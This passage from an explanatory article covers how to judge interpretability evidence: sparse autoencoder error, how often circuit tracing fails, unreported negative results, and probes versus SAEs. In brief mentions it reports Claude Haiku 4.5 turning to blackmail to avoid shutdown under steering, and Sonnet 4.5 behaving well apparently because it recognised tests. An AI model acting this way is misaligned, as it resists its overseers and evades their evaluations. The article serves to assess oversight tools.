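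Some of the unexplained variance probably comes from concepts too rare to have a latent, which a larger dictionary might capture. Some comes from shrinkage, the underestimation of active latents. Templeton and colleagues think shrinkage significantly harms their SAEs, but it would have to be severe to account for most of the missing variance. A reconstruction with every component 20 percent too small would leave only 4 percent unexplained. The activity may also have structure that a few directions can't capture. A quantity such as a date might trace a curve, which takes more and more straight directions to approximate closely. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise could explain part of the irreducible error.

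But what the dictionary fails to rebuild is not all noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 9B and found that a linear function of the original activation could predict a large part of the SAE's error. Noise unrelated to the activation could not be predicted this way. They divide the unexplained variance into absent features, linearly predictable error and nonlinear error.

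The size of a dictionary's reconstruction error, and how much of that error is linearly predictable, depend on the text the dictionary was trained on. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares dictionaries trained on clinical text with Google's general-purpose ones for the same model. On clinical text, the specialised dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. The general dictionaries had apparently missed medical structure that a dictionary could have represented. A developer who measures variance explained on general web text could therefore overstate how well the dictionary covers a specialised subject, such as virology.

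Incomplete reconstruction matters most when a paper claims that something is absent. If a developer reports that no deception feature activated during a test, the result covers only the features in the dictionary. In the invented case, a component of length 1 in a centred activation of length 10 accounts for 1 percent of the variance, so the unexplained 35 percent could contain 35 components of that size. Small components can matter, since how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to its influence. Switching off every known deception feature wouldn't settle the question either if the researchers add back, unchanged, the part of the activation that the dictionary missed, because any trace of deception in it would still reach the later layers.

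To support the stronger claim that the model doesn't represent deception at that layer, a developer also has to examine what the dictionary fails to rebuild. One way is to train a simple classifier to detect deception from the SAE's errors alone. If it works on new examples, the dictionary has left out something relevant. If it fails, the claim becomes more plausible, though a better classifier might still succeed. The developer can also run the model on the rebuilt activations and test a particular ability. If Sonnet could no longer list the London boroughs, the rebuilt activations would lack something the task requires, even if the average loss had hardly changed.

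### The numbers that make a claim checkable

A reader needs five things to judge a claim about reconstruction:

1. The layer, and the place within it.
2. The test text, including its source, the length of the passages, any tokens left out and any rescaling of the activations.
3. The number of live latents and the average number active per token.
4. Variance explained relative to the average activation, with a second figure that leaves out the largest direction.
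5. The increase in loss over the unmodified model when the rebuilt activation, the average activation and zeros each replace the real one.

In the invented case, the three increases are 0.2, 2.0 and 8.0. A reader can use these to calculate both versions of loss recovered, as 1 − 0.2/2.0 and 1 − 0.2/8.0, so the developer doesn't have to reveal the model's actual loss. A compute-equivalent figure is a useful addition if the developer also publishes the curve used to calculate it.

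## How often circuit tracing fails

A dictionary that reconstructs most of a model's activity still gives researchers only the parts of an explanation. They must also work out how those parts produced a particular answer, and circuit tracing, the method that produces attribution graphs, often doesn't show them. In their March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the share is hard to quantify. They also say that the cases they highlight are successes.

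### From a prompt to a published graph

Suppose researchers want to know why a model completes "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" with "San Francisco". Getting to a published diagram takes seven steps, and they can lose part of the explanation at each one.

They start by training a cross-layer transcoder. A language model alternates attention layers, which carry information between tokens, with MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron), which process the information at each token. The transcoder learns to rebuild the output of every MLP layer from a small number of active latents. Each latent reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

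$$\mathbf{r}_m = \sum_{l \le m} \sum_i a_{l,i}\, \mathbf{d}_{l,i \to m}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_m$ is the rebuilt MLP output at layer $m$, $a_{l,i}$ is the activity of latent $i$ at layer $l$, and $\mathbf{d}_{l,i \to m}$ is the direction this latent adds at layer $m$. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that single-layer transcoders would tend to learn a new copy of the same feature at each layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once.

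Cross-layer transcoders make graphs simpler, but they can hide real steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic team had a model complete an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with a missing country. Single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced the Copenhagen features to a group in the first layer, so if the model really does use that repeated reinforcement, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

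Next, the researchers freeze attention by recording how much each token attended to the earlier ones on this prompt and holding those values fixed. They also freeze the rescaling of activations. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear, so they can add effects together. But the graph can no longer show *why* the model attended to the word "Bridge".

Third, they add error nodes, which hold the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstructions. The stand-in model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, however bad the transcoder is. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. Error nodes also have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

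Fourth, they compute the arrows. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If the bridge feature has an activity of 2.5 and a connection of 0.4 to the San Francisco feature, the arrow is worth 1.0. To rank the nodes, the researchers ignore minus signs, rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, multiply along every path to the output, and sum over the paths. Only active latents get a node, so a feature that mattered because something switched it off doesn't appear.

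Fifth, the graphs are pruned. By default, *Circuit Tracing* typically removes about nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 arrows, which loses roughly 20 percent of the behaviour explained. The team calls its choice of pruning thresholds arbitrary.

Sixth, researchers name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The Anthropic team tried automatic grouping but found no version good enough for all its claims. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, try to automate graph interpretation. Naming is error-prone even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature against every possible sum. From text examples alone, the Anthropic team thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

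The published diagram, which is what most readers look at, usually shows only the parts of the pruned graph that the researchers found most noteworthy. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the diagram explains, because it leaves out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model. In the bridge example, they would suppress the bridge features and check whether the San Francisco features weaken and the answer changes. The test is less strict than it sounds for three reasons. They often have to push features to negative multiples of their original activity, because setting them to zero changes too little. They typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. With attention frozen, a direct arrow is nearly certain to pass the test, so only effects further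 along the chain are informative.

Such tests on Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59 gave mixed results. When the team suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but it produced 91. The team reports both results and cautions against drawing strong conclusions from them.

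In a more systematic check on 20 prompts, the team compared the graph's estimate of each feature's influence on later features with the measured effect of removing that feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graph's arrows reflect real influence to some degree. But longer chains of arrows are less reliable. When the team disturbed both the stand-in model and the original, the two models' responses were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged significantly over the following layers.

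Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to run these tests only after picking their case studies. Both are good practice because they make it harder to fit the explanation to the result. Readers still need to know how many of the chosen cases failed the test.

### Which figures belong to which model

*Circuit Tracing* covers two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model, and their figures are easy to mix up. It reports in the introduction that the stand-in model matches the original model's output in about 50 percent of cases, but does not name the original there. The detailed results show that this figure is for the 18-layer model.

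| Largest dictionary for each model | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Same most likely next token as the original | 50% | not stated in the text |
| Completeness score, one example graph | 0.80 | not stated in the text |
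| Replacement score, same graph | 0.61 | not stated in the text |

The agreement test ran the replacement model without error nodes on randomly sampled text where the original model had predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80 percent confidence. Haiku's dictionary has nearly twice the error of the small model's, so its replacement model may agree with the original less often.

The last two rows measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of all paths to the output, weighted by strength, that run back to the tokens of the prompt without starting at an error node. An invented graph for the bridge prompt illustrates the difference:

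| Node | Input from features or tokens | Input from errors | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "San Francisco" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| San Francisco feature | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Bridge feature | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.56 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.8 + 0.56} \approx 0.79$$

$$\text{replacement} = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50$$

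On average, features and tokens account for 79 percent of each node's input, but only half of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt. This second figure, the replacement score, falls with every step because each step adds error.

This explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the single-layer graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the single-layer one. If every step keeps the share given by the completeness score, $0.80^{2.3}$ is about 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. So the cross-layer graph scores higher mainly because it has fewer steps,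 and if the model performs the steps that the graph merges, part of the higher score is undeserved.

Pruning also lowers completeness, since the removed nodes then count as errors. For another prompt, which asks for an acronym, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. With the default setting, the graph had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and with a harsher one it had 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. A developer who published the 27-node graph with the unpruned graph's score would overstate how much the smaller graph explains.

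These scores also don't track how well the stand-in imitates the model. In August 2025, *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. In that review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to imitate the model's predictions more closely. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705. Neither score measures whether a person learned anything from the graph, which is what the one-quarter estimate describes.

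### What blocks an explanation

One of the main causes of failure is that the graphs don't explain how attention patterns form. *Circuit Tracing* reports many cases in which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless". The Anthropic team asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku correctly answered B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found by hand three features that seem to mark correct answers. Interventions confirmed that these features matter, but much of the researchers' account remains conjecture.

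Researchers have since worked on this gap. Neuronpedia (2026) offers a tool from the OpenMOSS group that adds attention to circuit graphs. The one-quarter estimate applies to the March 2025 method, and newer versions may do better.

Error nodes can block a trace completely. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters and capitals, for password-stealing software. Its refusal features were active, but the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered them, because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They think this is unsurprising, since the text was so unlike the transcoder's training data. This is a problem for safety work, which often involves such unusual inputs. The joint review also reports that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

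Circuit tracing fails less visibly when an explanation depends on inactive features. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, researchers need to see that these features are inactive, but the graph omits inactive features. The team found them by running the same question with an invented name, Michael Batkin. This method works well when researchers already suspect what to compare, but working that out is often difficult.

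Graphs can also be too big to understand. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Their examples are mostly short prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, from April 2026, observes that work on model failures has mostly used short prompts or toy settings, and builds graphs for longer inputs with a different attribution method. Time estimates based on short prompts are a poor guide to long agent transcripts, and the joint review lists graphs for thousands of tokens as an open problem.

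Some graphs mislead even though they look complete. The Anthropic team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a "say *during*" feature in the graph for one prompt might play no part in the next. The joint review notes that attribution graphs for addition show a set of lookup tables, while other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Readers could not detect either problem from a graph alone, and a success rate based on readability would include both kinds of graph.

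### Testing the method on a known mechanism

Researchers can catch such mistakes by tracing a behaviour they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 small. The model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain neurons in the MLP layers suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

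Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents, which matched the model's next token 59 percent of the time. It built a graph for one prompt and took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers. It then measured what those features did for about 100 starting years and hand-picked some of the clearest or most interesting features to present.

The results only partly match the earlier account. Many features promote larger numbers, but the one with the strongest effect on the answer "18" promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another has an effect only when the starting year is 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promotes small numbers instead. A fourth promotes even numbers after odd starting years, which does not help find a later year. The texts that activate a feature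 most strongly often suggested a different role from the one the team measured.

Goodfire concludes that the results replicate and validate the method's ability to find interesting structure, though it describes the picture as somewhat less clean than the earlier one. That is a fair summary if success means finding relevant features, but the result is closer to a partial failure if the goal is to recover the known mechanism. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from many prompts instead of one might remove some of the distractors.

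Other replications have succeeded. The joint review describes one of Haiku's best-known results, in which the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by activating features for Texas and then for Austin. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B showed the same two steps, along with a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. Arora and colleagues reproduced a case study from the Haiku paper using ordinary neurons and got analogous results, so the finding is less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder. Because all of these replications start from a published success, they show that some successes hold up elsewhere but not how often the method fails on a new prompt.

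Later figures don't show how often circuit tracing fails either. Goodfire's 59 percent and the replacement scores for GPT-2 measure how closely a stand-in matches a model or how much of a graph avoids error nodes. The joint review discusses failures at some length but doesn't report the share of prompts on which the method failed.

### Turning a quarter into a statistic

Reporting the one-quarter estimate was unusually candid, and most readers would have guessed a higher success rate from the case studies. But the paper doesn't state how many prompts the researchers tried, how they chose them or what counts as "satisfying insight". The researchers also found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether the model had no plan in the other half or the dictionary had no feature for it.

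To measure how often circuit tracing fails, researchers need to fix the set of prompts before anyone sees a graph. If they choose prompts as they go, they will learn what works and start to favour it, and they may reword prompts that fail. The failure rate also depends on whether they count prompts or behaviours. If a team tries 20 behaviours with five wordings each and gets 25 good graphs, its success rate per prompt is 25%. Those graphs could all come from five behaviours or include at least one for each of the 20, so the method may have explained anywhere from a quarter of the behaviours to all of them.

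The Anthropic team computed its average graph scores on 260 short passages sampled from public text, which would be a reasonable starting set for judging success. The set should also include prompts that the model gets wrong, since invented answers are among the behaviours people most want to explain.

The team also has to write down in advance what counts as success. For example, a graph could succeed if a rater can trace a path of named features from the prompt to the answer within two hours, predict an effect at least two steps along that path, and see that effect in an intervention whose strength and layers the team fixed beforehand. A readable graph would still count as a failure if the predicted effect didn't appear.

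At least two people should rate each graph without seeing the other's rating. If two raters each pass 25 of 100 graphs but both pass only 15 of the same graphs, they agree on 80 percent of the graphs, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.47. The success rate would be 15 percent if both have to pass a graph and 35 percent if one is enough.

With those rules in place, a quarter becomes a number with an interval, calculated with the same formula as for readable latents:

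| Successes | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| 25 of 100 | 25% | 18–34% |
| 65 of 260 | 25% | 20–31% |

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If five wordings of the same behaviour always succeed or fail together, 100 prompts count as only 20, and the first row applies. At one to two hours per graph, two raters would need 200 to 400 hours in total for 100 prompts, which is feasible for a company that can train a 30-million-latent dictionary.

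The report should also say what happened to every prompt, as in this invented example:

| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Path found, and the intervention had the predicted effect | 25 |
| Path found, but the intervention contradicted it | 5 |
| Attention contained the missing step | 30 |
| Error nodes blocked the trace | 20 |
| The important features were probably inactive | 8 |
| No clear path within two hours | 12 |

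A developer who didn't publish the full table could exclude the 50 prompts blocked by attention or error nodes as unsuitable for the method, and report a success rate of 50 percent. The breakdown also shows that handling attention better would help most, since it could make up to 30 of these prompts traceable. A larger dictionary might do the same for some of the other 20.

The failure rate matters most when a developer traces a model's behaviour and finds nothing worrying. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a harmful mechanism produced an answer, and a graph would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If the graph shows nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075/0.975, or about 7.7 percent. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that a failure to find problems would justify only a "very modest update". The example assumes that harmful mechanisms are as easy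 to trace as the model's behaviour on the prompts the team tried, which nobody has tested.

Outsiders can't measure how often circuit tracing fails on Haiku, but they could on open models. By August 2025, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Two raters could judge a random sample of 100 by a written rule and publish the first failure rate of this kind, though it would apply only to small models and to prompts that users chose.

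## Finding the negative results and comparisons that are missing

A failure rate can count only the attempts that researchers report, so a reader also has to look for the ones they left out.

### What twenty attempts do to one success

Suppose a team tries to steer 20 behaviours with a method that doesn't work. Each attempt has a 5 percent chance of a spurious success, perhaps because any push of that size would have changed the output on the few prompts tested. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

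$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

So the team has a 64 percent chance of finding something to publish, but a reader who sees only the success will think it had only a 5 percent chance of happening by luck.

The reader can correct for this if the team discloses that it tried 20 behaviours. Luck alone produces one success in 20 on average, and five or more only about 0.3 percent of the time. The team could also set a stricter test that gives each attempt only a 0.25 percent chance of a spurious success, which would lower the chance of at least one in 20 attempts to about 5 percent. But the count has to include every variation. A team that tries each behaviour at five steering strengths and keeps the best has made up to 100 attempts. If those attempts were independent, at least one spurious success would be almost certain under the original test.

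A literature can become misleading in the same way when many teams each test a method on one behaviour and only the successful teams publish. Suppose researchers try a method on 100 behaviours. It really works on ten, and their tests detect eight of those. Another four or five behaviours pass the tests by chance. The published record then shows twelve or thirteen successes and no failures. More than a third of those successes are false, and the method looks reliable even though it works on only one behaviour in ten.

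### Features that do nothing when steered

Steering experiments are the first place to look for unreported failures. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes small and unfinished findings in its Circuits Updates and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The May 2026 issue gives an example of a denominator for steering, meaning the total number of attempts against which successes are counted.

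In one model, researchers found two features that both seemed to stand for the colour green. Suppressing one made the model say that grass is red, but when they suppressed the other, it still said green. The second feature was connected to later features for hex codes, the numbers that represent colours in web pages, and suppressing it did change the model's answer about the hex code for green. A report that a feature "had no effect" therefore has to state which prompt was used.

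The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature steered, meaning that it changed the output on the chosen prompt. The team chose this ratio of 10 in 30 to 50, so it doesn't show how often features steer in general, but readers can see the failures alongside the successes. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to steer. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which is the evidence that feature galleries usually show, the model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each one promotes improved it to 0.355. With only ten groups, this is a small test.

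The same note doesn't give the number of features tested in its most striking example. The researchers tested "several" features related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to try to prevent its own shutdown. One feature made the model resort to blackmail, and the others had no effect.

As with attribution graphs, a full report would follow a plan fixed in advance and count every outcome. It would also steer with random directions of the same size, to show how often any disturbance has the intended effect. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

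| Outcome | 50 features | 50 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | 10 | 2 |
| Some other change | 6 | 5 |
| Incoherent text | 9 | 11 |
| No change | 25 | 32 |

### Dropped hypotheses and omitted prompts

Papers usually present only the explanation that held up. Anthropic's November 2025 issue is an exception. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions the researchers gave it. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

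The researchers tested whether the model had lost track of the right answer, and found that in 93 percent of cases its "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option. They also ruled out the possibility that the model selects the right answer and then reverses it late in processing. The explanation they kept is that a refusal feature interferes with the attention heads that pick out the answer, and suppressing that feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. They also report that suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option did not consistently work. These details let a reader see which explanations the researchers considered and where the one they kept is weakest.

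Leaving out a prompt can matter as much as leaving out a hypothesis. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents evidence suggesting that Haiku refuses requests for bomb-making instructions once it recognises that they are about *making* a bomb. A month later, Anthropic's April 2025 issue described a prompt that the team had examined but left out of the paper. The prompt spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters, and Haiku refused it without appearing to use any features for making bombs. Haiku still refused when the researchers changed "make" to "detect", and circuit tracing could not explain why. Someone who read only the paper would have thought its account of refusal was more general than it is.

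Searches that find little are also easy to leave out. The Sonnet paper's appendix lists safety-relevant features, but Anthropic didn't report until its September 2024 issue that even its largest Sonnet dictionary contained few features specific to bioweapons. It mentioned this while describing a remedy, which was to add synthetic text about bioweapons to the dictionary's training data. The new dictionary had more specific features, including one for modifying pathogens.

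### Simpler methods that do as well

A method can work and still be unnecessary if a simpler one works better. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs performed worse than a much simpler method, a linear probe, at detecting harmful requests. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. The team had expected a classifier using only a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

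The experiments used Gemma 2 9B IT, an open chat model from Google. The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar prompts, and then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets. This last set included new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. It also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

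The team scored the linear probe by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single SAE latent | Could not fit even the training prompts | Worse than the probe, though close in some cases |
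| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations | About 0.002 below the first probe | 0.039 to 0.048 below the first probe |

The exact scores for the SAE latents appear only in plots. The last row suggests that the SAE discarded some information about harmful intent when it rebuilt the activations.

The team tried to give SAEs a fair chance. It suspected that Google's existing SAEs did badly because their training data contained no replies from the chat model, so it trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. The team's data cleaning, however, worked against the SAEs. By examining SAE latents, the team had found that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, and it removed this and similar clues from the data. Otherwise, the linear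 probe might have relied on the clues and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. SAEs were therefore useful for finding faults in the dataset, though Smith and colleagues think simpler methods could have found them too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on many more datasets, including ones with few examples, wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their informal account, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. Promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong simpler method for comparison. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Anthropic researchers, however, had found a slight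 advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the DeepMind experiment actually tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Nanda replied that the result was one factor among several, along with failures on other tasks and known faults of SAEs. Marks's objection is a good reason not to conclude that SAEs find the wrong concepts, but a linear probe is still the better starting point for detecting harmful requests to this model.

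The March post announced that the team was giving SAE research a lower priority, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the wider change of course. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging its progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It came to think that this measure had taught it little about what SAEs were good for, and that practical tasks had taught it far more. It now chooses a measurable task linked to safety and tries the simplest methods first. The team also changed course because it was disappointed by the field's progress towards fully reverse-engineering models, and because newer models showed more worrying behaviour that it could study. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concluded that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but perform worse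 than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

The main example in the December account comes from a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. According to Google DeepMind, SAEs did not beat this simple method. The account also cites a counterexample in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

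DeepMind published a failure of a method it had invested in heavily, and few developers have done anything comparable. But the March experiments used Gemma rather than Gemini, Google's closed model, so outsiders could have found much the same result. The post is therefore weak evidence of how readily a developer reports failures that only it can see.

### Models on which the method was not shown

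If a paper demonstrates a method only on a small model, the developer may not have tried a larger one, or may have tried one and got disappointing results. Anthropic's August 2024 issue reports an example of disappointing results on a larger model. The researchers were reproducing a method, developed outside Anthropic, for using a model to explain its own features. They gave the model a prompt such as "The meaning of the word X is", inserted a feature's direction at the X and let the model finish the sentence.

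In an 18-layer research model, the method worked well for simple concepts such as "big" and "sport". For a feature about Michael Jordan, the answer depended on the strength of the insertion, and at best the model said "he is the greatest of all time" without naming Jordan. The method also worked for some features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the researchers found that it succeeded less often on larger models and was more sensitive to insertion strength. They give no success rates. A reader who had seen only the small model's answers would have overestimated how well the method worked on Sonnet.

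### How many Circuits Updates report a failure

The eleven issues from August 2024 to June 2026 contain 18 items. Four present no experimental results: a theoretical note and a literature review in Anthropic's July 2025 issue, a guide to careers, and a recipe for training dictionaries in Anthropic's January 2025 issue. Of the other 14, eleven are mainly positive, three are mixed, and none has a failure as its main result. Two of the mixed items are the bomb prompt and the self-explaining features. In the third, from Anthropic's June 2026 issue, the researchers trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. Its features identified the right turn from a set of ten 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for an ordinary SAE, but a judge model chose them as the better full description of a turn 77 percent of the time.

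This sorting involves judgement, and several of the positive items contain smaller failures. In the April 2025 issue, for example, Anthropic's team could interpret only six of the ten features that activate most often in the Haiku dictionary, and the October 2025 issue mentions variants of a training method that brought no consistent gain. Even so, the count is surprisingly low for an outlet meant for preliminary work. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, so the team must see many more failures than it writes up. A failure's absence from Circuits Updates therefore doesn't show that it didn't happen.

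### Should developers publish null results?

One argument for leaving null results out is that writing up a failure takes time from work that might succeed. Failures are also ambiguous. A method can fail because of a bug, a bad setting or an unsuitable task, and Smith and colleagues found it hard to draw a clear conclusion from their own result. When methods are immature, a failure may also soon be out of date. Anthropic once reported that a sparsity penalty called tanh produced many uninterpretable latents that were active very often. By August 2024 the problem had gone away. The researchers' best guess was that other changes to training had fixed it, but they had not tested which.

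But the tanh case also shows how cheap a correction can be, because Anthropic needed only a paragraph to tell readers that the earlier warning no longer applied. Ambiguity is a reason to describe a failure carefully, and it applies to successes as well, since a bug or a lucky setting can produce those too. The cost depends mostly on the format. Google DeepMind modelled its own progress updates on Anthropic's, for findings that did not justify a paper, and the first one openly included negative results. Researchers have proposed platforms for collecting such reports, but a developer can simply add a few sentences to its own site:

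> We suppressed 40 features in one model on five prompts each, at a strength fixed in advance. We counted a feature as a success if suppressing it changed the answer as predicted on at least three prompts. Four features met this criterion, 29 had no effect and seven made the text incoherent when suppressed. We did not try other layers.

A short report like this helps only if the developer chooses to write it. Preregistration makes failures harder to hide because researchers deposit a dated plan that lists the features, prompts, strengths and rule for success, and later account for every item on it. With the 20 behaviours, readers would see all 20 in the plan.

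A team can explore freely until it has a hypothesis and then preregister the steering experiment meant to confirm it. This addresses the usual objection that exploratory research can't follow a plan, which has some force here because SAEs seem to be best at discovery. A bigger difficulty with closed models is that a developer could run the experiment privately and register it only after it had worked. An outside auditor would need access to the records of earlier runs to rule that out.

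## Judging interpretability evidence in system cards and incident reports

A developer cannot preregister an incident, because it investigates only after a model has done something alarming. Its system card or incident report may then include a sentence such as "the model believed it was being tested", which is a claim about one moment in one transcript. The disclosures that suit a dictionary of latents help little in judging such a claim. If 70 percent of a random sample of latents are readable, a reader can estimate how many of the millions outside the sample are readable too, but cannot tell whether one particular reading was right.

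To judge a claim about an episode, a reader needs to know how the developer found the episode, how many others the developer examined, which layer and tokens the reading came from, and how often the tool gives the same reading when the claim is false. Claims about a model's beliefs are especially hard to check because there is no record of the true belief to compare with the reading. The developer has to test for something that would follow if the model held the belief, such as a change in behaviour when the prompt changes.

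Much of Anthropic's recent evidence about single episodes comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced them in May.

### From an activation to a paragraph and back

An NLA produces a paragraph of English, unlike an SAE, whose latents somebody still has to name. The NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

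1. The researchers record the activation for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rescale it to a length of 1.
2. They insert it into a fixed prompt, in the place of a word, and the first copy (the activation verbalizer) writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. The second copy (the activation reconstructor), cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation.
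4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the rebuilding error.

This is the same squared error as in an SAE's loss. The reconstructor learns from it directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to a smaller error become more likely.

Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers gave them preliminary training. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped, and trained both copies on its answers. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The preliminary training brought variance explained to 30–40 percent, and the main training raised it to 60–80 percent.

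### Why a good copy can come with false sentences

The error applies to the paragraph as a whole. Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation from a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge with three claims, and the reconstructor explains 70 percent of the variance. Deleting one claim at a time gives these invented results:

| Claim | True? | Variance explained without it |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about a San Francisco landmark | Yes | 40% |
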